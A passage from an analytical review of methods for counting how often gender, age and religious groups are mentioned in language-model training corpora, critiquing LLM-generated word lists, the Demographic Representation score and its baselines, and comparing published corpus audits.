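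The other way is to keep the order in which the model wrote the words, on the assumption that it starts with those most closely tied to the group. Görge and colleagues did this for age and religion, taking the first 100 words for each group. But if the merged list puts the runs one after another, its first 100 words probably all come from the first of the 15 runs. Ranking words by how many runs produced them would avoid this.

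### How much of a hand-made list the model reproduced

Gender was the only attribute with a published list long enough for comparison. Görge and colleagues used as the reference the 171 pairs they had kept from the older list of 222. They tried two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| List | Words | Share of the reference covered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, female | 589 | 52.6% |
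| Llama 3.3 70B, male | 426 | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1, female | 1,154 | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1, male | 1,358 | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 after selection and review, female | 142 | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 after selection and review, male | 142 | 55.6% |

GPT-4.1 covered far more of the reference than Llama, so they used it for everything else. But its lists were also two to three times as long, because it repeated itself less between runs, and a longer list almost automatically covers more. A smaller share of its words were in the reference, about 12% of the female words and 11% of the male words, compared with 15% and 22% for Llama. GPT-4.1 is still the better choice if a person checks the result, since a reviewer can delete a bad word more easily than think of a missing one, but it would be a worse choice without that check.

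Görge and colleagues selected the 300 pairs with the most frequent male words and the 300 with the most frequent female words. The two sets overlapped heavily, leaving 324 distinct pairs. The reviewer kept 142 of them, so more than half of the pairs that had passed every automatic step were unsuitable.

Coverage fell to about 56%, but the new list is better than that figure suggests. Görge and colleagues argue that the 46 female and 47 male words their list adds matter more than the reference words it lacks, because selection by frequency favours common words. This can't be true of every word. The list omits "governor", "host" and "master", which are male words in the reference, but includes "warlock", which is surely less common in news and encyclopedia articles. Omitting them is correct under the criteria, since a governor, for example, can be a woman. The error is in the reference, which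 went through the same review but kept "governor", so agreement with it is only a rough guide to quality.

### The lists for age and religion

For age and religion, the reviewer started from the first 100 words for each group.

| Group | Example of a rejected word | Reason for rejection | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | "learner" | Association | 83 |
| Middle-aged | "parent" | Ambiguous | 19 |
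| Old | "respected" | Association | 81 |
| Buddhism | "monk" | Ambiguous | 18 |
| Christianity | "European" | Association | 53 |
| Hinduism | "chaturvedi" | Name | 33 |
| Islam | "hafiz" | Name, and no counterpart | 75 |
| Judaism | "conservative" | Association | 38 |

The middle-aged list is short because English has few words for middle-aged people. It has many for children and old people, partly because schooling and pensions depend on age. Most of the words GPT-4.1 produced for middle age could apply to adults of many ages. Parents can be 20 or 80, and Görge and colleagues point out that some grandparents are 40.

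They attribute the different lengths of the religion lists partly to history, since English has more words for Christians than for Buddhists. That is reasonable for those two religions, but it doesn't explain why Islam has the longest list. Much of that list consists of Arabic terms and family names, which suggests that the reviewer applied the criteria less strictly there.

### The published lists against the criteria

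Görge and colleagues print all their lists in full, so readers can check them. The clearest failures concern names. They give "chaturvedi" as their example of a Hindu word removed for being a name, but it is still on the final Hindu list, along with the similar surnames "dwivedi" and "trivedi". The Jewish list has "cohen" and "levi". These words also refer to descent from the priests and Levites of ancient Israel, which may be why they stayed, but in web text they will mostly be names. The Muslim list has at least ten familiar surnames, including "abbasi", "ansari", "farooqi" and "zaidi". A sentence about a dentist named Dr Ansari would therefore count as a mention of Muslims, even if the dentist were not Muslim.

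These names distort the comparison between religions because the Christian list lacks comparable names such as "Markus" or "Peter", although some of its titles, like "bishop" and "pope", are also surnames. The Christian list also contains "orthodox", which describes many Jews too. The phrase "Levi Cohen, an Orthodox rabbi" would therefore count as three mentions of Judaism and one of Christianity.

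Ordinary words cause more trouble in the age lists. "Ancient", "veteran" and "sage" count as old, "minor", "elementary" and "primaries" as young, and "middle" as middle-aged. If a sports report included the invented sentence "The veteran striker, 29, picked up a minor injury in the middle of the second half", the program would record one old, one young and one middle-aged person. "Middle" is probably so much more common than the other 18 words on its list that the count for middle-aged people is mostly a count of that word.

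"Boomer" is on the middle-aged list too. Baby boomers were born between about 1946 and 1964, so the word fits middle age in an article from 2000 but not in one from 2026. Corpora mix text from many years, so no fixed list can put a generation's name in the right age group for all of the text.

The gender list is better but has its own problems. It includes "god" and "goddess", so a corpus with a lot of religious writing will seem to mention more men than it does. Nearly all its pairs put the male word first, but "bride-groom" and "brides-grooms" are reversed. The list also includes "groom-bride" and "grooms-brides", so a program that assigns gender by position would count each of these words for both genders.

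The religion lists, as printed, contain "muslim", "jew" and "christian" but not "Muslims", "Jews" or "Christians". If the program matches only the printed forms, this is a serious gap, because stereotypes about a religion often use the plural, as in "Muslims are ...". Those sentences would never reach the stereotype detector unless they contained another listed word.

One member of the research team did all the reviewing, and some of the decisions are hard to reconcile. The reviewer rejected "respected" as too much of an association for old people but kept "venerable". The reviewer also rejected "grandparents" as ambiguous but kept "granduncle" and "grandaunts", although a person can become a granduncle at 40 as well. A second reviewer would have exposed such cases and made it possible to measure agreement. With only 324 pairs and about 800 single words to check, a second review would not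 have taken much work. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that the lists would benefit from more advice from linguists.

### Do the model's associations get into the list?

A language model learns its vocabulary from the kind of text that the analyst wants to examine. If the analyst asks it for words for old people, it may list words that often appear near mentions of old people in its training text. The bias in that text would then affect the measurement through the word list.

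Some of this did happen. Despite explicit rules against associations, the draft included the rejected words "European" for Christians, "learner" for the young and "respected" for the old. These are much milder than the insults in the prompt's bad answers. Those answers may have kept insults out of the draft, or GPT-4.1 might not have written "terrorist" anyway. Only a run without the bad answers could settle that. Either way, the insults were poor examples of what the reviewer had to remove, which was mostly neutral or flattering words. Bad answers such as "European" might have been more useful.

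Models have learned the stereotypes. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), people and language models answered the same questions about how society sees groups such as bisexuals and heterosexuals. They rated how well certain attributes described each group, picked the most descriptive term and added keywords of their own. The models reproduced stereotypes, but the questions had asked for them, so the result is weak evidence about what a model will do when told to list labels and avoid associations.

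*The truth is no diaper* (2025) is more reassuring. It compared the words that people and models associate with a given word, including in Slovene. The models mostly gave synonyms or near-synonyms and seldom changed the part of speech, while people's answers were more varied. This is useful for listing group labels, because a near-synonym of "Christian" is likely to be another label, whereas a freer association might be "church" or "Sunday". But the lack of variety could also make the model miss slang and unusual terms.

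Reviewers are least likely to remove associations they share. The final list for old people contains "wrinkled", "white-haired", "crone" and "curmudgeon". A curmudgeon is a bad-tempered person, and the idea that such a person is old is a stereotype about age. If an analyst used this list to study whether a corpus links old people with bad temper, some of the link would come from the list. The model may have proposed the word, but a person approved it, presumably because old age seemed to be part of its ordinary meaning. Reviewers from different countries and age groups would be more likely to notice the stereotype.

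### Words that nobody wrote down

The human review can only delete words, so it can't add missing ones. The list for young people has "subteens" and "zillennial" but not "teen", "teens" or "baby". The Buddhist list has "rimpoche" but not "rinpoche", the more common spelling of the title. The model may not have written the missing words, or they may have been removed later.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that language models have a general tendency to leave items out of the lists they write. In one experiment, they gave models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fitted. The smallest model in one family had an F-score of 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, where 1 is perfect. The largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. Missing vocabulary can't explain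 the difference between the tasks, because the models were given all the candidate words in both.

When Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in answer lists, the models reviewing them spotted wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check a wrong word directly, but has to redo the original task to find a missing one. The finding is about models, but the same reasoning applies to human reviewers. A review that only deletes words can remove errors, but it also makes the list less complete if it deletes any good words.

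These results only partly apply to writing word lists. The main experiments used a single answer without extended reasoning. With reasoning, the gap almost vanished for GPT-5.1 when there was a simple rule to follow, but no such rule defines the English words for Christians. The 15 runs in Görge and colleagues' method also recover some of the words that a single answer leaves out. But repetition can't recover a word that the model never produces, and there was no reference list for age or religion to show how many such words there are.

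### Other ways to get and check the words

If models judge words better than they list them, it makes sense to take candidate words from elsewhere and have the model sort them. *Explain the Flag* (2026) did this for terms that insult a group. It collected entries marked as derogatory or offensive in Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 filtered and sorted the English and French entries, and two legal professionals corrected its output. Experts prepared the Greek list by hand. This approach can still miss words that Wiktionary lacks, but the gaps don't depend on which words a model lists. The labels that Stranisci and colleagues drew from Wikidata have the same advantage.

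*LIBRA* (2025) takes its candidates from the corpus. It starts with a broad set of seed words for the social groups under study and uses a language model's embeddings to find similar words in local text. The search can therefore find regional terms that a model would not write unprompted. However, it can also return associations such as "nurse" alongside real labels, because they occur in similar contexts, so someone still has to apply the fourth criterion.

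Some checks need no human judgement. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a list of 429 rare words for a test of small language models, then looked up each word in WordNet, a public-domain dictionary list and a table of word frequencies, none of which depend on Gemini. Every word appeared in at least one, and the published list shows the result for each word. Görge and colleagues' rule that a word must occur in the corpus is a weaker test of spelling, because corpora also contain misspellings and surnames. Their list of words for old people contains "oldman", which a dictionary lookup would probably have flagged.

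A good way to check a pair of words is to swap one for the other. For *Beyond Model Weights* (2026), a study of fairness in diffusion language models, a person judged whether swapping the words in each pair would change only the social group. "Veteran" and "minor" fail this test as age words because, for example, replacing "minor" with "toddler" turns "a minor injury" into "a toddler injury", which makes no sense. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* applied a similar rule to Spanish and French job titles suggested by GPT-5.3-mini. It kept a pair such as "actor" and "actriz" only if both words named the same occupation and differed only in grammatical gender, which left 100 pairs in each language.

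Group labels are harder to validate against real usage. *Splits! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale* (2025) had a language model write over 23,000 short word lists, each a guess about how some demographic group talks. It scored them automatically on text, checking whether the group used the words more than others did and whether the list was trivial, such as "Catholic" and "Eucharist" for Catholics. Prompts that named only the groups, without a topic, produced more trivial lists. This is mildly encouraging for word lists like those of Görge and colleagues, because it suggests that a model asked about a group tends to give obvious words for it. But the usage score can't identify the right words for a corpus analyst, who wants words that other people use about the group.

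Word sense disambiguation, of the kind Udagawa and colleagues use, could allow some ambiguous words back onto the list. "Monk", for example, could return with a gloss such as "a man who belongs to a Buddhist religious order". This would take more computing, but it would recover mentions that are lost when the list includes only unambiguous words. The gain could be large for the Buddhist list, where "buddhist" itself is the only everyday English word.

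Other projects have used stricter human review than one person's reading. For *ArabDiscrim* (2026), a collection of Arabic Facebook posts about racism and discrimination, a web search for dialect words produced 480 candidates. Only 87 met the requirement of three independent sources and agreement among native speakers. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) had 20 schoolteachers, university staff and native speakers review its material on Indian identity groups, and removed or reworded attributes that confused caste with ethnicity.

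A wider panel might also have changed the caste terms in the Hindu list. The list has "brahmin", "kshatriya", "vaishya" and "shudra", the four traditional classes, but not "dalit", the word for people whom the caste system placed below all four. As a result, a sentence insulting Dalits never reaches the stereotype detector unless it contains another listed word. A reviewer could defend the omission, because some Dalits are Buddhists or Christians, which makes the word ambiguous as a label for Hindus.

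## How is unequal representation turned into a number?

Matching the word lists against a corpus gives a total for each group. Görge and colleagues counted 235,461 female and 592,243 male labels in Small Heap, a 50-million-token sample of web text, news and Wikipedia, or about 2.5 male labels for every female one. One ratio is enough for two groups, but five groups have ten pairwise ratios. An analyst who wants to compare corpora, or track one corpus as it changes, needs a single figure.

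The usual choice is the Demographic Representation (DR) score. It comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark known as HELM, which applies it to text written by models to find groups that they mention too little or too much. Görge and colleagues use the same formula on training text:

DR = ½ × the sum, over all M groups, of |the group's share of mentions − 1/M|.

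A group's share is its mentions divided by the mentions of all M groups together. The vertical bars give the size of the gap, ignoring its sign. For gender, there are 827,704 mentions, 28.4% female and 71.6% male. Each share is about 21.6 percentage points from 50%, so half the sum of the gaps is 0.216.

The formula halves the sum because each mention above one group's equal share is missing from another's, so the sum counts it twice. The score is therefore the fraction of mentions that would have to switch groups to produce an equal split. In Small Heap, 178,391 male labels would have to become female.

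| Attribute | Mentions in Small Heap | DR score | Highest possible score | Score divided by the highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male 592,243; female 235,461 | 0.216 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Age | Young 42,281; old 12,101; middle-aged 6,977 | 0.356 | 0.667 | 0.53 |
| Religion | Christian 16,725; Muslim 5,416; Jewish 4,227; Hindu 724; Buddhist 377 | 0.409 | 0.8 | 0.51 |

With more than two groups, the score can miss large changes, which is a serious weakness because HELM introduced the measure partly to detect erasure. Christians are the only religious group with more than a fifth of the mentions, so the religion score is their excess over that share, 60.9% minus 20%, or 0.409. Mentions can shift among the other four groups without changing the score, as long as none of them exceeds 20%. If all 377 mentions of Buddhists were replaced with mentions of Hindus, the corpus would not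 mention Buddhists, but the score would be the same.

### Comparing one attribute with another

The highest possible score is 1 − 1/M, where M is the number of groups, and it occurs when one group has every mention. That group's share is then 1 − 1/M above the equal share, and the other M − 1 groups are each 1/M below it, which also adds up to 1 − 1/M. The score is half the sum of these differences.

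HELM gives this maximum. Görge and colleagues give 1/M instead, which must be a mistake, because it would limit scores to 0.333 for age and 0.2 for religion, and their own scores exceed both. The formulas agree for gender, which has two groups. The mistake matters for comparing other attributes, since they advise readers to take each attribute's maximum into account.

Religion is the most skewed attribute in Small Heap by raw score, but age is the most skewed once the scores are divided by the maximum. The difference between 0.53 and 0.51 is too small to mean much, especially since the age counts include words like "middle" and "minor" that often don't refer to people.

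Other measures would give a different ranking. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), a study of how domain experts can help correct skewed datasets, describes the representation rate, which is a group's count divided by that of the largest group. The lowest rate is 0.40 for gender (women), 0.17 for age (the middle-aged) and 0.02 for religion (Buddhists), so religion is by far the most skewed on this measure. The DR score measures how many mentions are out of place overall, while the representation rate measures how far a particular group is behind the largest one.

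Neither shows how much text the figures come from. HELM illustrates the DR score with four sentences that contain five male words and two female ones. Their score is 0.214, almost the same as for all of Small Heap. But if a coin toss decided the gender of each of those seven words, a split at least that uneven would occur 45% of the time, so a DR score is hard to interpret without the word counts.

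### An equal split or population shares?

The 1/M in the formula is a baseline, chosen so that equal mention counts as no bias. HELM and Görge et al. both say that an analyst can use a different baseline. If the baseline is each group's share of a population, the score measures population bias.

For religion, the most recent worldwide figures are in Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025). In 2020, 28.8% of the world's people were Christian, 25.6% Muslim, 14.9% Hindu, 4.1% Buddhist and 0.2% Jewish. Another 24.2% had no religion and 2.2% belonged to other religions. Görge and colleagues have no word lists for the last two categories, so the comparison below rescales the other five shares to add up to 100%.

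| Religion | Share of mentions | Share of population | Gap from an equal split (20%) | Gap from population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 60.9% | 39.1% | +40.9 points | +21.8 points |
| Islam | 19.7% | 34.8% | −0.3 | −15.1 |
| Judaism | 15.4% | 0.3% | −4.6 | +15.1 |
| Hinduism | 2.6% | 20.2% | −17.4 | −17.6 |
| Buddhism | 1.4% | 5.6% | −18.6 | −4.2 |

The DR score falls only from 0.409 to 0.369, but the results for individual religions change a great deal. Jewish mentions are the only ones to cross the baseline, going from slightly under-represented to strongly over-represented, at more than 50 times the Jewish share of the population. Muslim mentions go from almost exactly an equal share to 15 points below the baseline. The Buddhist shortfall, which was the largest, mostly disappears. Only the Hindu shortfall stays about the same size.

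The choice of formula can even change which baseline the corpus seems closer to. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which multiplies each group's share of mentions by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to its baseline share, then adds up the results. For Small Heap, the divergence is 0.54 from the equal split and 0.71 from the world population, so the corpus seems further from the population than from equality. The DR score gives the opposite order. The results differ because the logarithm responds to ratios, and the ratio of the Jewish share of mentions to the Jewish share of the world population is very large.

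An analyst who prefers population shares also has to choose a population. Pew Research Center puts the United States at 64.0% Christian and 29.7% unaffiliated in 2020. That leaves 6.3% for all other religions, so Christians make up at least 91% of the Americans who belong to one of the five. By that standard, Small Heap mentions Christians far too rarely. The choice of population also matters in the survey's own check of HolisticBias, the dataset of descriptors for test sentences. The survey's conclusion that the dataset over-represents non-Christians is based on a Christian share of 44.4% in the dataset and 63% in the population. Compared with the world figure of 28.8%, the dataset would over-represent Christians.

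One argument for an equal split is that a model learns about a group from text that mentions it, and someone who asks about Buddhism deserves as good an answer as someone who asks about Christianity. An equal split also needs no outside statistics, so the survey falls back on it for attributes such as ability and body type. It is hardly controversial for gender, because women and men each make up about half the population.

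For religion, however, the target depends on how the analyst defines the groups. Counting Catholics and Protestants separately would raise their combined target from a fifth to a third. Adding Sikhs as a sixth group would lower every target to a sixth. Görge and colleagues say they chose the five religions with the most members, but the world has more Sikhs than Jews, so by that rule they should have included Sikhism before Judaism.

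Population shares avoid this problem, since splitting a group also splits its target. They are also closer to what the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. But they allow very little text about small groups. The Jewish share of the population corresponds to about 75 of the 27,469 religious mentions in Small Heap. To match that share, a developer would have to delete over 98% of the Jewish mentions or add about 1.5 million mentions of the other four religions. Few developers would want to do either, and it is hard to see why the number of living adherents should decide how much an encyclopedia contains about a religion's history.

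One can also argue for using neither, because learning may depend on whether a corpus has enough text about each group in absolute terms. *Explanatory Debiasing* describes such a standard, called data coverage, which sets a minimum number of examples for every group. In its example, a medical dataset has 500 patients with mild symptoms, 250 with severe ones and 150 with moderate ones. If the minimum is 200, only the moderate group is too small.

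By this standard, the size of the corpus matters a great deal. The 377 Buddhist mentions in Small Heap are very little to learn from. A trillion-token corpus with the same proportions would have about 7.5 million, yet its DR score would also be 0.409. Developers usually find the minimum by testing when a model starts to fit its data too closely or too loosely. This is feasible for a program that sorts patients but much harder for a language model, which has no single task.

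An equal split is a sensible default for gender. For religion, a minimum count seems more useful than either set of shares, even if it has to be a rough guess. Görge and colleagues accept that some imbalances may be fine or even necessary, depending on the use.

### Should a longer word list count for less?

The word lists range from 18 words for Buddhists to 75 for Muslims. A longer list can match more mentions, so a group might have a higher count even if the text doesn't mention it more often. One remedy is to divide each group's count by the number of words on its list.

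Görge and colleagues say that HELM does this and that they deliberately do not, but HELM's published definition has no such division. It adds up every occurrence of every word on the list. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package that includes the score, also starts from plain counts. Dividing would make little difference for HELM anyway, because its lists are nearly equal in length: 20 words each for women and men, 20 surnames each for Asian and white people, and 16 for Hispanic people.

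For Small Heap, dividing by list length would cut the age score from 0.356 to 0.188. Middle-aged people, with only 19 words on their list, would go from 11% of the total to 36%, and old people would become the least represented group. The religion score would fall only to 0.388, but Jews would overtake Muslims. The gender score would not change, since both lists have 142 words.

Görge and colleagues argue that dividing a group's count by the number of words in its list would hide real differences, because a corpus that uses more of the many English words for Christians does mention Christians more. Division would also make a group look underrepresented if its list included many rare terms. For example, adding 19 words for middle-aged people that never occur in the corpus would halve that group's adjusted count, although the text and the number of matches would stay the same.

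So the plain counts are the right choice, but the lists may still cover some groups better than others. The number of words on a list doesn't reliably indicate its coverage, because one common word can match more mentions than fifty rare ones. Checking a sample of unmatched sentences for missed mentions is more work but tests coverage directly.

### How well the score held up in tests

Görge and colleagues tested the score in three ways. First, they scored Small Heap Neutral, a version of the corpus whose makers had replaced gendered words with neutral ones and "he" and "she" with the singular "they". The gender score fell from 0.216 in the original to 0.145, as the male share fell from 71.6% to 64.5%. The total number of gendered labels also fell.

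The score fell from 0.216 to 0.145, as expected, but more neutral wording does not always lower it. The score depends on the balance between male and female labels, and neutral wording removes both. If the rewriting had removed nine tenths of each, the text would have become far more neutral and the score would have stayed at 0.216. If the only label left had been a single "king", the score would have risen to its maximum of 0.5. The score fell because the rewriting removed a larger proportion of the male labels. The result is therefore a reasonable check that the score tracks balance, but a low score is not evidence of gender-neutral language.

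In the second test, Görge and colleagues cut the lists for young and old people to their 19 most frequent words, to match the length of the list for middle-aged people. The age score changed by only 0.0083, and the order of the groups stayed the same.

In the third test, Görge and colleagues calculated the score with only the most frequent word for each group, then added the second most frequent, and so on. The score soon levelled off for all three attributes. For gender, once the lists had 30 words each, adding another word changed the score by less than 0.00001. They conclude that shorter lists would have been enough to calculate the score, though they keep the long ones for stereotype detection.

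Both tests with shorter lists show that rare words hardly affect the score, as expected, since a few words make up most of any text. "He" and "his" occur so often that adding "warlock" can't make a visible difference. When an analyst adds words in order of frequency, each one contributes less than the one before, so the curve has to flatten eventually, even if the list contains the wrong words.

The tests therefore provide no evidence that the frequent words are right. Suppose that nine out of ten matches for middle-aged people were false, mostly because of the word "middle". Without them, the group would have about 700 mentions, and the age score would be 0.434 instead of 0.356. That change is more than nine times as large as the one in the list-length test, and adding more rare words would not reveal it. The tests also don't cover common words that are missing from the lists. The score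 approaches its value for the words on the lists, although Görge and colleagues describe that level as the value that complete vocabulary coverage would give. Reading a sample of the matches for perhaps the top ten words in each group would take a few hours and would be a better check of the score's accuracy than the convergence curves.

### What the score leaves out

The score does not show which group has more labels. A corpus with 71.6% female labels would also have a score of 0.216, so the group counts have to accompany the score.

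The DR score also contains no information about how the text describes a group. The score would be the same whether the 5,416 Muslim mentions in Small Heap all came from reports on terrorism or all came from wedding announcements. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) defines social bias in relation to both a set of groups and a target concept, so an analyst would ask, for example, whether a text associates "scientist" more with men than with women. The DR score compares groups without a target concept. Raising a group's count can even worsen bias against it if the added text is hostile.

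Counting labels is also an imperfect way to count people. HELM warns that such measures can be brittle, in part because writers label some groups more often than others. People tend to state a person's gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". If a hospital newsletter calls nine women "the nurse" and one man "the male nurse", the count is one male mention and no female ones.

The score covers the people mentioned in the text but not its authors. A collection of sermons by male priests about the Virgin Mary might contain more female labels than male ones, even though no woman wrote any of it. To measure representation among authors, an analyst would need information about them, which web text often lacks.

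Finally, the corpus score doesn't depend on how mentions are spread across documents. The 724 Hindu mentions could come from several hundred news reports or from one long history of a temple, and a model would probably learn more varied things from the news reports. Görge and colleagues' program also calculates a score for each document, but those scores are hard to combine. If half the documents mention only women and the other half only men, in equal numbers, every document has the maximum score of 0.5 while the corpus as a whole has a score of 0. A short article with a single "she" also gets 0.5. Counting the documents that mention each group at least once would be more informative. The program already records which document each sentence came from, so this would take almost no extra work.

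## What have counts of real training corpora shown?

Small Heap is tiny compared with the text that developers train on. FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web pages from Common Crawl, together hold 30.9 billion documents. Researchers have audited several large corpora, but they used different measures. Some audits count words, some count documents that contain a word, and some measure which words occur together.

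These methods can give different results for the same text. Suppose a corpus has nine short news items, each with one "he", and one novel with fifty uses of "she". An analyst who counts documents would find "he" ahead by nine to one, while one who counts words would find "she" ahead by fifty to nine. A measure of association would show which words tend to accompany "he" and "she", but not which pronoun is more common.

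### Where the text comes from

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, the newest large audit, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to every document in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 with a program that reads only the web address. The program looks for an explicit country setting, then checks the site against a table of 1.3 million address patterns from earlier crawls, and finally falls back on hints such as the national ending ".de". It found a country for 25.6% of the documents, leaving 23 billion without one.

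The largest combination of language and country is English from Britain, with 1.33 billion documents. Much of the text not assigned to a country is probably American, because American sites mostly have addresses ending in ".com", which doesn't indicate a country. The United States may therefore supply more of the corpus than Britain.

The labels also agree poorly with other signs of origin. In a sample of the program's most confident labels, 22% matched the country of the server and 41% matched the country declared in the page's code. Al Ghussin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as an error. A site with recipes for Egyptians, for example, can be in Arabic, on a French server and under a ".com" address. Their view is reasonable, but an analyst still has to decide what "from Egypt" means before counting anything.

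One result changed completely when the analysis used more data. Earlier versions took their English text from a sample about one fiftieth the size of the full collection, and several regions, including the Caribbean, seemed to lack text on the cultural topics under study. With all the documents included, each of the 19 regions had at least 50 documents on each of the 14 topics, so the gap had come from the sampling. However, 50 documents is very few in a corpus of 30.9 billion, and the topic labels are unreliable. When two people sorted 100 topics by hand, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.25, and the final automatic labels matched their agreed answers 22% of the time.

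A large number of documents can also come from very few sources. Al Ghussin and colleagues modelled topics for 5,954 combinations of language and region. In 34% of them, a single website supplied more than half of the documents, and in 83 combinations one site supplied all of them. The site was typically a multilingual portal or a content farm with machine-translated pages, so a region can appear well covered even if hardly anyone there wrote the text.

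An older audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), used server locations to estimate where the pages in C4 came from. C4 is an English corpus of 156 billion tokens from a single Common Crawl snapshot. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each had 0.1% as many or fewer, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The web-address method probably understates the American share, while this method probably overstates it, because sites elsewhere often rent space in American data centres.

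Still, the shortage of text from poorer regions doesn't depend on either method. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material averaged less than 0.2%, with no sign of recent improvement. Languages are also unevenly represented. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers. The direction of the imbalance is well established, but the exact percentage for a country depends on how the analyst located the text.

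### Men and women

Researchers have counted gender more often than any other attribute. They usually find more male than female terms, but the newest count is an exception. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used to fine-tune its OLMo 3 model. They found 7.7% more female than male nouns and pronouns.

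They then had a language model classify the gender associated with mentions of 15 occupations. Most of the occupations leaned male, so a dataset can have a small surplus of female words overall and still mostly show men at work. However, the team chose three types of jobs, two of which are mostly male in US labour statistics. Even an accurate description of the American workforce would have leaned male for most of these jobs.

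In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues used a much longer list of 220 occupations. They searched Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus used to train the first OLMo model. For each occupation, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations leaned female, and the most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

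Their bias score is the distance from an equal split, which for two groups is the same calculation as the DR score. It averaged 0.25 across occupations, equivalent to a split of 75 to 25. Construction scored 0.37 and computing 0.32, while cleaning scored 0.02 and healthcare support 0.01. Women can be under-represented even where the score is low. They do most of the work in healthcare support, so a nearly equal split there is below their share of the workforce. Thaler and colleagues also compared Dolma with US labour statistics and found that women were under-represented in most occupations.

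Counting the gendered words that occur near an occupation doesn't establish the gender of the person who has the job. In "Her plumber was late", the method links a female word to "plumber", although the sentence doesn't give the plumber's gender. The classifier that Gadhia and colleagues used is meant to avoid this error. Most occupations lean male under both methods, so the result probably isn't an artifact of either one.

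It is harder to say whether fine-tuning data have become more balanced over time. Thaler and colleagues also found that, in the data used to fine-tune the first OLMo model, gendered words that occur with occupations were 61% male and 39% female. The 7.7% female surplus in the OLMo 3 data is for gendered words anywhere in the dataset, so comparing the two figures does not establish that the balance has reversed.

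Earlier audits by model developers counted the documents that contained each pronoun. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias tests that also examined training data, quotes Google's 2022 figures for its PaLM model: 41% of the data points contained "they" or its other forms, 30% contained "he" and 14% "she". *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its model, gives 28% for "she". The two figures for "she" can't be compared directly, because Google's is a share of all the data and Meta's is a share of the documents that contain at least one of the pronouns in the study.

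Meta's figures also show that the choice of words to count can change which gender a corpus seems to favour. "He" appeared in more documents than "she", but "female" was more common than "male", probably because people tend to state a person's gender when it is unexpected, as in "female pilot".

*ROBBIE* applied one method to many public datasets, so its figures can at least be compared with one another. In most of the datasets, more documents contained "he" than "she". The ratio reached 3.78 in text from HackerNews, a site where programmers share and discuss news.

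The best evidence for languages other than English comes from a method that Derner and colleagues developed for Spanish and Valencian. They applied it to four collections of Spanish sentences with English translations, taking two samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The table lists some of their results with the other counts.

| Text | What the researchers counted | Male count for each female one |
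|---|---|---|
| PaLM training data, quoted in *ROBBIE* | Documents containing each pronoun | 2.1 |
| HackerNews, in *ROBBIE* | Documents containing each pronoun | 3.78 |
| Small Heap, in Görge and colleagues | Words from lists of 142 per gender | 2.5 |
| Web pages in English, in Derner and colleagues | Nine words per gender | 1.07 in both samples |
| The same web pages in Spanish | Nouns and pronouns for people, by grammatical gender | 4.03 and 4.54 |
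| News in English, in Derner and colleagues | Nine words per gender | 3.08 and 3.44 |
| The same news in Spanish | Nouns and pronouns for people, by grammatical gender | 6.04 and 5.22 |
| Official texts in Valencian, in Derner and colleagues | Nouns and pronouns for people, by grammatical gender | 2.03 to 2.88 |
| Fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, in Gadhia and colleagues | Male and female nouns and pronouns | 0.93 |

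The web pages are almost balanced in English but have more than four masculine words for each feminine one in Spanish, even though the sentences are translations of each other. Part of that gap arises because the Spanish method counts masculine plurals as male. News is the most male of the four collections by both methods, so that finding is more reliable than any single ratio.

The lower Valencian figures come from university bulletins, government journals and parliamentary records. Derner and colleagues suggest that the figures are lower because official writers follow more inclusive conventions. This is plausible, but the subject matter also differs from that of the Spanish collections, and nobody has separated the two effects.

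In these corpora, text that people wrote for purposes other than training models usually contains more male words than female words. This surplus appears in several languages and with every unit of counting. The ratio ranges from almost even to about six to one, depending on the kind of text and the method. The one clear exception in the table is a dataset that developers assembled for fine-tuning.

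Urchs (2025), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination in Natural Language Processing*, built a system that identifies the people in each article and records how the text names and describes them. This comes closer to counting people instead of words or documents. Urchs applied the system to 1.8 million German newspaper texts from four decades. A corpus covering that much time can show whether the coverage of women has changed, which is difficult with a typical web crawl. For example, Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of the pages in C4 dated from 2011 to 2019.

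### Religion, race and age

For other attributes, audits depend more heavily on ambiguous words. *ROBBIE* and *Llama 2* both searched for the descriptors in HolisticBias, the dataset of terms for test sentences. In the *ROBBIE* results, "white" and "black" were the most common terms for race or ethnicity, probably because they are also colours, and "european" came next. The counts for "old", "senior" and "older" were similarly inflated. Searches for the HolisticBias terms for disability and sexual orientation have the same problem, since words such as "pan" have other meanings.

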